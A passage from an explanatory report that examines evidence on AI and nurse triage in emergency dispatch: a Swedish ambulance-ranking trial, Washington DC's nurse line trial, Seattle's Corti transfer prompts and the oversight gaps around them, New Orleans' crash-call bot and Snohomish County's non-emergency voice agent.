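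To estimate the effect of the overrides, Spangler and colleagues checked how often, across the whole AI group, the AI's top-ranked patient had the highest NEWS, regardless of who got the ambulance. This was true in 72.2% of situations, an odds ratio of 1.56 against the control group. Dispatchers overrode the AI in about 126 of the 660 situations, and by this measure the overrides did more harm than good, because following the AI every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices.

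That is weaker support for compulsory compliance than it looks. The analysis was not planned in advance, and it counts an override as a mistake whenever the AI's patient had the higher NEWS, even if the dispatcher had a good reason that vital signs don't capture. Spangler and colleagues had themselves argued in 2019 that staff must be able to override such a score, because the model leaves out factors that matter in complex cases. The AI ranked patients with breathing difficulties, infections or fever, and elderly patients with general complaints, higher than dispatchers did. Breathing rate and temperature are both part of NEWS, so a measure based on NEWS will tend to favour those choices, and it gives no weight to severe pain in a patient with normal vital signs.

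The confidence colour was more informative than dispatchers seem to have realised. The AI's top-ranked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed the AI almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had followed every red, high-confidence mark and otherwise decided as they did, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as if they had always followed the AI. A service could therefore leave low-confidence cases to its staff with almost no loss of accuracy, at least as measured by NEWS.

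Trust did not clearly change over the trial. The odds of compliance fell by an estimated 2% a month, just short of statistical significance. If that decline was real, the odds at least halved over the 46 months, so a service that adopted such a tool would need to keep measuring compliance.

### How firm the result is

Lee and colleagues rated MADLAD at high overall risk of bias, a worse rating than they gave the Copenhagen trial. The MADLAD researchers had planned to analyse 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping at 1,245 reduced the trial's chance of detecting a real effect and made its estimate less precise.

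The result also depends partly on estimated vital signs. Where neither the ambulance crews nor hospital records supplied a value, the researchers used multiple imputation, which generates several plausible values for each missing one, repeats the analysis with each set, and pools the results. The values are drawn at random, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, can move the main result to either side of the significance threshold. They had originally planned a simpler method with five sets of values, but switched to pooling ten because they thought the simpler one would produce too many false positives. They ask readers not to treat the P value as a verdict, which is sensible because a difference of 5.8 points is equally good evidence at P = .047 and P = .053.

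The dispatchers' behaviour is a more serious worry. They could see which group a situation was in, and the researchers had expected some of them to press the button again if no mark appeared. The researchers programmed the server to put repeated requests for the same patients in the same group, but a dispatcher could still get round this by adding another patient.

Some apparently did. The server should have split the situations evenly, but 969 landed in the AI group and 876 in the control group. The researchers excluded 350 randomisations, nearly all because the dispatcher had run a new comparison with the same patients before sending anyone an ambulance. Of those, 200 had started in the control group, compared with the 175 expected from an even split. If dispatchers tried again mainly when they found a choice difficult, the control group would have lost some of its difficult cases, making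 the AI look less useful than it is. Other patterns could make it look more useful. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and average NEWS, so the researchers consider a serious bias unlikely.

Some patients also withdrew. An ethics board had allowed the researchers to enrol patients without asking first, since nobody can seek consent while deciding where to send an ambulance. The researchers wrote to the patients afterwards and had to drop a whole situation if any patient in it declined. This removed 250 situations, or 17% of those remaining. The excluded patients resembled the others, so the main effect was a smaller sample.

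### Why almost every patient had a label

The trial could check each choice because both patients were going to get an ambulance, even though one had to wait longer. The choice affected when a crew measured a patient's vital signs, but rarely prevented the crew from measuring them. Depending on the vital sign, crew measurements were missing for 11% to 14% of patients, some of whom had found another way to hospital. Adding measurements from emergency departments reduced the missing share to less than 5%.

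This was partly deliberate. Spangler and colleagues chose priority 2 patients because nurses had judged them to be at fairly low risk, and because they would avoid the dangers of being referred elsewhere without an ambulance. This choice made the trial safe and also provided labels for the patients whom dispatchers ranked lower.

The researchers then had to decide which label to use. Judging the choices by the four outcomes that the model predicts would have favoured the AI, which had been trained on those outcomes. Dispatchers may have had a different and equally reasonable idea of who needs an ambulance. Some of the outcomes also depend on the decision under test, since a crew might treat a patient differently after a long wait. NEWS looked more neutral because it is based on the patient's vital signs, which come before the crew's treatment and the hospital's decisions.

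Spangler and colleagues connect this to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability is independent of its goal. A model can be excellent at predicting a proxy that is a poor guide to who needs an ambulance, and testing the model against the same proxy would never reveal the problem.

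However, NEWS is less independent of the model than this argument requires. The researchers chose the 4:2:1:1 weights so that the score would behave like NEWS in their earlier data, but the dispatchers had not been trained to match NEWS. The outcome with the largest weight, the crew's first check of breathing, circulation and consciousness, also overlaps heavily with the vital signs in NEWS.

The trial also compared the groups on a combination of the model's own four outcomes, using the 1,106 situations from the first site. Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest combined outcome 69.6% of the time with the AI and 63.0% without it, an odds ratio of 1.31. Spangler and colleagues take the similarity to the NEWS result as evidence that the model's predictions are well aligned with NEWS, but they built in some of that agreement when they set the weights.

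### Whether anyone fared better

NEWS is itself a proxy, and not an ideal one for these patients. *Random forest machine learning method outperforms prehospital National Early Warning Score* points out that NEWS was designed for hospital wards, so its thresholds may not suit ambulance patients, and cites a review that found only extreme scores informative. Ward, Lindskou and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine learning to improve predictive performance of prehospital early warning scores* that such scores produce many false positives among ambulance patients.

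The average NEWS in the trial was about 3, which is far from extreme. If one patient scored 2 and the other 3, the trial counted one choice as right and the other as wrong, although the difference may have meant little. The average gap between the patient who got the first ambulance and those who waited was 1.08 points with the AI and 0.62 without it, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (P = .086). NEWS can also miss serious illness. Ruth, who was awake and breathing normally with an aching back, might have had a score near zero during her heart attack.

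The wait can also distort the result, because the crew measures the delayed patient later. Suppose one patient would score 4 and the other 2 when the dispatcher sends the ambulance to the first. If the second patient has worsened to 5 by the time another ambulance is available, the trial would record an error, although the dispatcher chose the patient who was sicker at the time. If the delayed patient had instead started at 5 and recovered to 3, the trial would record the wrong choice as correct.

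Scores do change this much. *Prognostic value of serial score measurements of the national early warning score* reports that, among emergency department patients with early sepsis, NEWS had risen in 38% and fallen in 41% within three hours. Those patients all had sepsis and were already in hospital, so the rates could be quite different for people waiting at home. Nobody took the waiting patients' vital signs at the start, so the change in their scores can't be calculated.

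This affects both groups in the trial, so it probably adds more noise than bias to the comparison between them. The full-compliance estimate is more vulnerable to bias. Whenever a dispatcher overrode the AI, the patient the AI had chosen waited. If patients tend to get worse while waiting, those patients would have had higher scores by the time a crew arrived, and the AI would appear to have been right more often than it was.

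Even if a patient's score did worsen, that would not show that the wait was to blame, because here too the counterfactual is missing.

The trial did not test whether the AI prevented any such harm. Both of its main measures concern who got the first ambulance, and even the combined outcome, which includes deaths, only shows whether dispatchers picked the patient who later did worse. To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would have to compare outcomes for everyone in the AI and control groups, including those who waited. MADLAD was far too small for that. In the 2019 study, 0.7% of priority 2 patients died within two days, and at that rate the trial would have had about 19 such deaths across both groups.

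### The callers who got no ambulance

The trial's monitoring committee identified no patient safety problems. That is reassuring about the patients in the trial, who all had an ambulance coming. But Region Västmanland reports that its centre refers about 35% of callers to other care or another form of transport, and none of them could enter the trial. *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses* (Spangler, Edmark and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of callers whom the two centres had referred to non-emergency care and found six avoidable harms that nobody had entered in the incident reporting systems.

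The model's training had a similar gap. The 2019 version was trained only on patients whom an ambulance took to an emergency department. This excluded people whom crews treated and left at home, although adding them back barely changed the results. The same check was impossible for callers who were never sent a crew, because three of the trial model's outcomes describe a crew's findings, treatment or driving, and those outcomes don't exist for these callers.

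Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that the trial does not show how well the tool would work for these callers, or for higher-priority patients. But they think services could safely try similar tools on higher-risk patients, who would still get an ambulance and have their vital signs taken. If a centre used the ranking to decide who gets no ambulance, it would be applying the model to people unlike those in its training data.

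## Washington and Seattle: sending callers to a nurse instead of an ambulance

Every patient in the Swedish trial had an ambulance coming, but callers sent to a nurse line may not get one. The dispatcher transfers a low-priority call to a nurse, who can send an ambulance or suggest a clinic or rest at home. Washington, DC, and Seattle both get this service from Global Medical Response, an American ambulance group. Washington ran its line without AI and tested it in a randomised trial. Seattle exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its rules on waiting times, and later added AI that prompts dispatchers to transfer callers.

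### Why Washington put nurses in its 911 centre

By about 2015, Washington sometimes had no ambulance left to send, even to a heart attack. Kevin Wilson, a data scientist who worked on the trial, explains the problem in *Episode 83* of the podcast Probable Causation (2022). Residents made about 1.8 calls to 911 per person per year, compared with 0.7 nationally. The city paid for more ambulances, but each one costs $1 million to $1.5 million a year.

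Residents had good reasons for calling so often. In the 1980s and early 1990s about a quarter of them had no health insurance, and the largely Black neighbourhoods east of the Anacostia River had few doctors. Emergency rooms could not turn away people who could not pay, so an ambulance was often the surest way to see a doctor. Nearly everyone in Washington now has insurance, and many of those neighbourhoods have clinics, but the habit of calling an ambulance has remained.

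The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (2022), a summary by the city government's research team, gives three reasons for the low-priority calls. Some callers couldn't tell whether they had an emergency, some had no regular doctor, and some had no way of getting to one. A nurse could help with the first two problems. To address the third, the city changed the rules of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to cover same-day rides to a clinic.

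Officials expected some residents to feel that the city was denying them an ambulance. WNYC's *Can Triage Nurses Help Prevent 911 Overload?* describes how Robert Holman, the fire department's medical director, went to neighbourhood meetings before the launch in April 2018. One resident asked him what would happen if she refused to talk to a nurse and wanted to go to hospital. He answered that it would depend on how serious her problem was. (In the trial, according to Wilson, callers who insisted on an ambulance got one.) Local activists complained that nobody had told them about the change, and the research team invited them in to discuss the evaluation, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?*

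### A coin flip on every eligible call

*A randomized controlled trial evaluating the effects of nurse-led triage* (Wilson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,053 calls over about a year, roughly 4% of the city's medical calls. The dispatcher first asked the usual scripted questions. A call qualified only if the answers led to one of 50 codes, out of thousands, for problems such as a sprained ankle or generalised pain. The caller also had to be an adult, ringing about their own illness and not in custody, and a nurse had to be free.

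The software then chose a group at random. In the nurse group, the dispatcher's screen showed buttons for the nurse line, a basic crew and an advanced crew. In the control group, the nurse button was greyed out. The researchers built the randomization into the software to avoid giving busy dispatchers another task.

Dispatchers in the nurse group could still send a crew immediately, and Wilson says they did so for about 40% of eligible calls. For the rest, they introduced the caller to a nurse in the same centre, who could send an ambulance, arrange a ride to an urgent care clinic, refer the caller to a primary care clinic, or recommend self-care.

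| | Nurse group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatched | 56% | 97% |
| Ambulance took the caller to hospital | 45% | 73% |
| Emergency department visit within 24 hours for a problem that was not an emergency or that primary care could treat* | 25.1% | 29.5% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours* | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Emergency department visit within six months* | about 43% | about 43% |
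| Primary care visit within six months* | about 43% | about 43% |

*Medicaid patients only, about half of the callers.

The effect on ambulance use is very large, and it is larger still for callers who spoke to a nurse, because the 56% and 45% include everyone whom dispatchers kept back. If the extra button made no difference to those callers, the whole 41-point fall in dispatches came from the other 60%. Dividing 41 by 0.6 gives a fall of about 68 percentage points among callers who reached a nurse. The same calculation gives 47 points for journeys to hospital.

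The nurses could probably have diverted even more callers. They had come from ordinary health helplines, and Wilson says that some of them sent ambulances too readily at first, now that they were part of 911. After retraining, they referred a growing share of callers to clinics.

The benefits outside the ambulance service didn't last. After six months, Wilson and colleagues detected no effect on emergency visits, primary care visits or Medicaid spending. One conversation with a nurse was unlikely to change how people used healthcare for half a year. The design also made a lasting effect harder to detect, because the software randomised calls rather than people. Someone who called several times a month could easily be in the nurse group one week and the control group the next.

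Wilson estimates that the city spent about $1 million on the program and avoided about $1.5 million worth of ambulance rides. He adds that this is not quite a saving, since a city can't buy or cancel a fraction of an ambulance. The real gain would be having a crew free when somebody has a heart attack. The trial did not measure that, and Wilson did not expect a noticeable difference because the trial included about 4% of calls.

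### Emergencies that could have escaped the trial

Thirteen callers in the nurse group had a time-critical illness, and all 13 quickly got an ambulance response. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that nurses caught dispatchers' mistakes, because the nurse group includes callers whom dispatchers never passed to a nurse. The number is also small, and a system that missed one such patient in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time.

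The researchers had the most trouble tracing the callers who were most at risk from a wrong diversion. Their main sources were the dispatch log, the ambulance crews' notes and Medicaid claims. The crews' notes usually helped to identify callers who went to hospital by ambulance. For the others, the researchers relied mostly on a phone number and on a name that a dispatcher had typed in a hurry. They had no insurance claims to search for the half of callers who were not on Medicaid.

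Suppose Ruth, the invented caller with the aching back, had lived in Washington with private insurance. A nurse recommends painkillers, and two days later her daughter drives her to hospital, where doctors diagnose a heart attack. None of the three sources would contain that diagnosis.

The figures on emergency department visits can't fill this gap. The fall from 29.5% to 25.1% covers only visits for problems that were not emergencies or that a primary care doctor could have treated. If a nurse mistook appendicitis for a stomach bug and the patient reached hospital that night, the visit would probably not count. The measure also seems to leave out most visits. Ambulances took 73% of the control group to hospital, but only 29.5% of the control group's Medicaid patients had a visit that counted. The McCourt School of Public Policy's summary of the trial, *How nurse-led triage is better connecting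 DC's 911 callers to appropriate care*, omits this restriction and describes the result as a fall in emergency department visits, which the trial did not establish.

Wilson and colleagues reported seven of the nine outcomes they had registered in advance. The registry entry, The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line*, lists all nine, and the two missing ones appear to be repeat calls to 911 within 24 hours and within six months. The 24-hour figure would have been useful because a second call within a day is one of the few signs of a failed diversion that a 911 centre can find in its own log. Wilson says that, judging by phone numbers, few people hung up and called back to get an ambulance, but this doesn't show how many diverted callers got worse and called again.

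The nine outcomes do not include deaths. Washington's policymakers had agreed before the trial to call the program a success if it reduced ambulance dispatches, ambulance journeys or non-emergency use of emergency departments, or if it increased primary care visits. A dangerous nurse line could have met those criteria, since refusing ambulances to sick people also reduces dispatches. The researchers checked safety separately, and Wilson says they found "no obvious negative health outcomes that we could detect".

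The trial is therefore strong evidence that a nurse line reduces ambulance use, and weaker evidence that it is safe. The safety evidence also comes from a cautious version of the line, which covered 50 mild codes and had dispatchers who kept back 40% of the callers. Washington has since extended the line to 24 hours a day and expanded it beyond the pilot. The McCourt School of Public Policy reports that staff triaged nearly 75,000 calls in six years and directed about 35,000 callers to care outside emergency departments. There has been no control group since the trial ended, so these figures can't show how the callers would have fared with an ambulance.

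### Seattle stops the clock

Seattle's fire department began transferring callers to a nurse line in February 2022. The nurses work for AMR (American Medical Response), the Global Medical Response subsidiary that also holds the city's ambulance contract, and they answer from a call centre in Texas. According to AMR figures reported in Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026), dispatchers transferred about 7,400 calls in 2024, and the nurses sent more than 1,000 of those callers (14%) to an emergency room by rideshare.

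AMR pays for these rides, which might carry someone with a broken finger, and sends a car only if the patient agrees. A car can sometimes arrive sooner than an ambulance, and it costs the patient less. But the driver has no medical training and gets no special information about the passenger. One of the most common complaints among these passengers was abdominal pain, which is usually harmless but occasionally very serious. A patient who gets worse on the way can't reach the nurse again and has to redial 911.

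Daniel Beekman reported in his Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, that most callers on the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance. Ordinarily AMR has to get an ambulance to a 911 patient within a set time or pay a penalty. When the nurse line opened, the fire department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by nurses had no time standard and the city no longer tracked how long they took.

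One argument for a looser standard is that once a nurse has spoken to a patient and judged that they can wait, holding the ambulance to the same deadline would defeat the purpose of triage. That doesn't explain why the city stopped recording the wait. Some other cities with nurse lines have kept response-time standards for these ambulances, and some automatically upgrade a call if the ambulance is late. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022, and Tim Burgess, then a deputy mayor, told Beekman they had not known about the change. Herbold said she would have objected.

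Unlike Ruth, thousands of these callers did get an ambulance crew each year. Someone at AMR presumably knew when each ambulance arrived and how the patient was, but the city had given up its claim to that information.

### Pamela Hogan

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, which ordered an ambulance. She waited more than ten hours, a delay the contract allowed, and called 911 back several times. According to her estate, she never received care, and she was later found dead in her apartment.

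Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR for wrongful death. Both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear exactly when she died and whether the wait killed her. They also said the nurse line was generally working as intended and helped crews reach true emergencies faster. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

The defendants had a point about causation. If nobody knows when a patient died, nobody can say whether an ambulance arriving after one hour or five would have found her alive and able to recover. The settlement didn't resolve this. But whether the wait was acceptable doesn't depend on the cause of death. A patient who keeps calling back about an ambulance that hasn't come is telling the service that something has gone wrong, whatever the nurse concluded earlier.

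It is also impossible to tell from the city's data whether Hogan's case was exceptional. Her wait became public because her estate sued and a reporter investigated. The city might never learn of a patient who waited just as long and recovered, or who died without relatives willing to sue.

AI had nothing to do with Hogan's transfer, which happened before the prompts began in December 2023. Some later accounts have confused the two. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, links the software to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The prompts may have harmed somebody, but Hogan's case is evidence only about the waiting rules, which still applied when the AI began suggesting whom to transfer.

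### A prompt that points away from the ambulance

Seattle's prompts come from Corti, which also made the cardiac arrest software tested in Copenhagen. The fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and rebuilt its call-taking process around its software. At first the department used the AI only to review completed calls, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). Staff could check only a small share of calls by hand, and the AI could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. These reviews are useful, but they measure whether dispatchers followed the protocol, not how patients fared.

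Since December 2023 the software has also monitored every medical call live. When it identifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it displays a message on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher can ignore without penalty.

The Copenhagen alert could only make a response faster or larger, so a crew would discover a false alarm on arrival. Seattle's prompt can reduce the response. If dispatchers wrongly follow it, a patient who needed an ambulance talks to a nurse in Texas instead, and may then wait for an ambulance that has no deadline for arriving. The nurse may catch the error, but if she doesn't, the fire department has no routine way of finding out.

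Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and the prompts were meant to make them more consistent. Beekman reports that Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director, said at a symposium in 2025 that the prompts had not done so. The number of transfers did rise. A 2024 press release from Corti quoted Sayre crediting its technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, but the department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026.

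Even the 32% increase is hard to interpret, because it compares transfers before and after the prompts began and so includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as rising demand or dispatchers growing used to a nurse line that was less than two years old. If the 7,400 transfers in 2024 reflect the whole increase, the earlier level was about 5,600 a year, and transfers rose by roughly 1,800 a year, or five a day, after the prompts began.

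Some or all of those callers may have been better off with a nurse. Dispatchers might have been overlooking suitable patients, and the prompts might have reminded them. The prompts may also have persuaded dispatchers to transfer callers they had reasonable doubts about. Either explanation would fit a 32% increase. To distinguish between them, the city would need to know what happened to the additional callers, particularly how many went on to need urgent treatment.

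The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Washington's dispatchers chose not to transfer about 40% of eligible callers. The trial did not test those decisions separately, so nobody knows how many were wise, but this discretion was part of the system that caught all 13 serious illnesses. Prompts that push dispatchers to transfer more eligible callers would reduce that discretion. Washington's safety result therefore doesn't carry over to Seattle, even though the same company employs the nurses.

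Sayre told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The published results show that the system can run on live calls and that transfers rose after it started. They do not show that the callers it picks out can safely go without an immediate ambulance, which medical validation would require.

### The case for the prompts

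The fire department and Corti have defended the system. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the department had taken a conservative approach, using live AI only in connection with the nurse line. He said dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" over each call. A Corti spokesperson said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, that the software supports their judgement rather than replacing it, and that the increase in transfers was consistent with those protocols.

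Lombard said patients' confidential information was not at risk. Corti uses Seattle's calls to train its AI for Seattle, but the company says it does not own the data and is not allowed to use it to train models for other customers.

Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a city council committee that "we only have so many units" to send and that the number of calls was rising rapidly, according to KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026). This shortage is the best argument for diverting callers, because a system that transferred nobody would leave fewer crews for cardiac arrests. Washington's trial shows that a nurse line can free a lot of ambulance time, but it did not test AI prompts. Seattle has published no estimate of how many crews its prompts have freed or how much sooner crews have reached patients as a result.

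The dispatcher's authority to override the AI is a safeguard, but it is easy to overrate. Dispatchers in the Uppsala and Västmanland trial were also free to ignore the AI, yet its advice changed about a quarter of their choices. Dispatchers need to have seen the AI give wrong advice to know when to override it, and Seattle's dispatchers would rarely see this if nobody tells them what happened to the callers they transferred.

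Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it was not clear whether the system was good or bad. The department pays Corti a total of about $260,000 a year but couldn't give a detailed account of the spending. In May 2026 it had no figures to share publicly on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers.

### A surveillance law that nobody applied

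A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city applied it to the fire department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends vehicles based on the caller's problem and location. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), written for the city auditor, examined the use of that software. The AI, which analyses what every medical caller says, has had no such review.

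Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he didn't see how the system could escape one. The ordinance covers analysis as well as observation. Although the city has long recorded 911 calls, and they are partly public anyway, a program that searches each call for reasons to suggest a different response does more than record it.

A surveillance review might not have settled whether the prompts were medically safe, but it would have made the department describe the system in public before using it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the city deployed the system without public disclosure. That is slightly too strong, because Corti had advertised its work in Seattle and the local news site The Urbanist had named it in an account of the city's AI pilots. Still, nobody told the callers, who could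 hardly have gone elsewhere if they had known. In Washington, by contrast, residents could question the medical director before the nurse line opened.

The department has promised to be more open. Lombard said the department was putting its next AI project, a note-taking tool for firefighters, through "the whole city process". Mayor Katie Wilson's office said it was writing a public framework for the city's use of AI, and another for reassessing uses that earlier administrations had approved.

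### The council asks questions

In September 2026 the city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the AI. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the committee's chair, Bob Kettle, said the city could not know whether Hogan's experience was an aberration without the missing records. Scoggins replied that it was up to AMR to track such calls, because they were lower-level emergencies and "now out of our system".

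That reasoning is circular. The city can stop following these patients because it believes they are not very ill, and it believes this because a dispatcher, perhaps after an AI prompt, judged so over the phone. If the dispatcher was wrong, the patient leaves the system because of that mistake, and the contractor keeps the records that might have revealed it.

Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider a time standard for ambulances that nurses order. Scoggins said AMR would have to agree, because it had signed a new five-year contract in 2025. He was open to asking, but the department had not yet done so. The council seemed less worried about the AI. Another member, Rob Saka, was glad that humans remained in the loop.

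Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating how well the AI program works, but did not immediately give details. Hiding a random half of the prompts, as researchers did with Corti's alerts in Copenhagen, and then matching calls to hospital and death records would be a better test of safety than measuring how often dispatchers follow the prompts, which would be easy but reveal little about harm. The randomized study would need many callers to detect rare deaths, but it could show much sooner whether the prompts led to longer waits or more repeat calls. The university would need AMR's arrival times to measure the waits.

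It would also need to check whether the prompts treat all callers alike. In November 2026 Beekman reported that a technology officer in Seattle's government had warned the fire department about this in 2019. The story, carried by The Daily Chronicle as *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), reports that the officer recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, and that they "apparently" led to almost nothing. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned bias based on accent, disability and race.

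The software could plausibly work less well for callers with accents. In Copenhagen, language barriers were common in the cardiac arrest calls that Corti's software missed, and that version analyzed only words. Scoggins told the committee that Seattle's prompts also respond to pace and tone. If that is right, people who speak slowly because of a disability, or who sound calm compared with the recordings used to train the software, might seem less ill than they are. Nobody has shown that this happens in Seattle. Testing for it would require outcomes for the transferred callers, broken down by group, and the city does not collect any outcomes for them.

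Experts quoted in the November report urged the city to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. The city does not appear to have suspended it, and there is no sign yet of a result from the university or a change to AMR's contract, which runs until 2030.

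## New Orleans and Snohomish County: AI that answers the call

In Seattle, a person answers every medical call, and the AI only makes suggestions to them. Some other American centres let software answer calls. New Orleans does this for one kind of 911 call, and Snohomish County, north of Seattle, does it on its non-emergency line. In both places, a call can end without the caller speaking to a dispatcher.

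### One question about a crash

Many people first heard of the New Orleans system through a mistaken news story. In July 2026 the Shreveport Times published Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), whose headline added "instead of a human". National outlets ran similar versions before the newspaper corrected its story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 centre, explained what the software does in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026).

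The tool comes from Carbyne, a maker of software for emergency call centres, and has been in use since autumn 2023. It takes a call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash to which the centre has already sent responders. It tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns them to the queue for a person. If they say yes, the software tells them that the centre is aware of the accident. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

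The district told Fox News that the software can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. The software is also not a large language model.

Karl Fasold, the district's director, says in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. Someone calling about a heart attack has to wait behind them, because dispatchers can't tell what a call is about until they answer it. The tool is much easier to defend than Seattle's prompts because it acts only when every dispatcher is busy, so it replaces a queue, while Seattle's prompts affect callers who are already talking to a dispatcher.

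In GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, Fasold estimates that the AI saves at least two hours of staff time a day in a centre about 40% short of full staffing. Carbyne, the vendor, reports in its case study *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* that distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", which could mean almost any improvement. Carbyne does not explain how it measured this.

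### Two emergencies in one place

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 31 acres, so in a city it can easily contain a second emergency. This will often do little harm. For example, a woman whose husband has collapsed in a flat above the junction will say no and go back to the queue, having lost a few seconds.

The rule also addresses some common worries about AI on 911 lines. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, says that software could miss a coded call for help, such as a victim of domestic violence pretending to order a pizza. Under the New Orleans rule, a request for pizza doesn't count as a yes, so the call should reach a person.

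The New Orleans software asks only whether the caller means the accident at a given place. The danger is a caller who says yes by mistake, such as a driver who comes across a second crash at the same junction and may not know it is the second. Wood remembers dispatchers making a similar mistake. A team was treating a critically injured patient when someone nearby called about a similar injury. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until somebody wondered why anyone would report it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead. The call was about a different crash.

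A caller may also be reporting a known crash but have new information about it. Someone who saw a passenger thrown down an embankment might assume that earlier callers had mentioned it. The software invites callers with further information to stay on the line, but the script the district describes doesn't tell them what the centre already knows.

Either caller might then hang up. The centre normally tries to ring back people who hang up before anyone answers, but Fasold told WWL that a caller who has said yes is "not an abandoned call", so staff don't have to. This saves work but removes a chance to discover the mistake. Staff would then be most likely to discover it if another witness got through or the crew at the first crash noticed the second.

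The tool has already handled calls about an emergency that was not an ordinary crash. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Fasold said that AI answered the first two 911 calls and passed them to a person, and that the centre recorded the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, GovTech reports. It is hard to see how those calls met the district's rule, since the first call about an incident can't concern a crash that somebody has already reported. Perhaps there was an unrelated crash nearby. The safeguard worked in that both callers reached a person. A dispatcher who heard that a truck had hit people might also have thought it was a hit-and-run.

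### The district checks its own recordings

The district says it reviewed every call the software handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. It could do such an unusually thorough review because the centre records these calls like any others.

Still, three months is a short time to look for a rare error. Carbyne counted about 3,500 events in one 90-day period. If the district reviewed a similar number of calls, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,200. (When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough 95% upper limit on the error rate.) At 39 calls a day, that maximum rate would mean about 12 errors a year.

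A larger review of the same kind might also miss the most worrying errors. A recording of a caller saying "yes, thank you" and hanging up sounds the same whether they saw the first crash or the second. To tell the difference, reviewers would have to compare the recording with later calls and responders' reports, and the district's published accounts don't mention such a comparison.

In Orleans Parish Communication District's *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold says the district will not use the tool for other 911 calls unless it can ensure that the tool works. He does plan to have AI answer callers' questions on 311, the city's non-emergency number, and told Axios that if it fails there, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is reasonable if people call 911 for emergencies, but they don't always do so.

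### Snohomish County's non-emergency line

Snohomish County's dispatchers answer both 911 and a ten-digit non-emergency number, which takes calls about problems such as noise and badly parked cars. Calls to the non-emergency number rose by 91% in five years, according to Snohomish County 911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024). Callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. In November 2024 the centre began using Ava, a voice agent made by the Seattle company Aurelian, to answer these calls. Ava uses generative AI, speaks several languages and can talk to many callers at once.

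The primer describes what can happen to a call:

- If it sounds like an emergency, Ava transfers it to the emergency queue.
- If the caller asks for a person, Ava transfers it to the non-emergency queue, where the caller may have to wait.
- If Ava can't understand what the caller needs, or the centre has reserved that type of call for people, it goes to a dispatcher.
- Otherwise Ava asks for the details and sends dispatchers a "card" with a transcript, which they can turn into an incident.

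FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* tested Ava by reporting a car parked in a fire lane. The call took about three minutes, and Ava said a dispatcher would review the report and follow up if needed. This review is a safeguard, because a dispatcher reading the card may recognise an emergency that Ava treated as minor. But the dispatcher reads it after the call has ended, without hearing the caller's voice. Ruth, the invented caller with the aching back, did not think she was having an emergency, so someone like her might well choose the non-emergency number.

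The software does seem to have taken a lot of work off the staff. Snohomish County 911's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 87,553 calls in 2025 under a heading for Aurelian, while other non-emergency calls fell from 191,839 in 2024 to 74,540. (The report doesn't define the Aurelian category, and its total to the end of 2025 is less than half of the 200,000 or more calls in news stories, which may include later months or count differently.)

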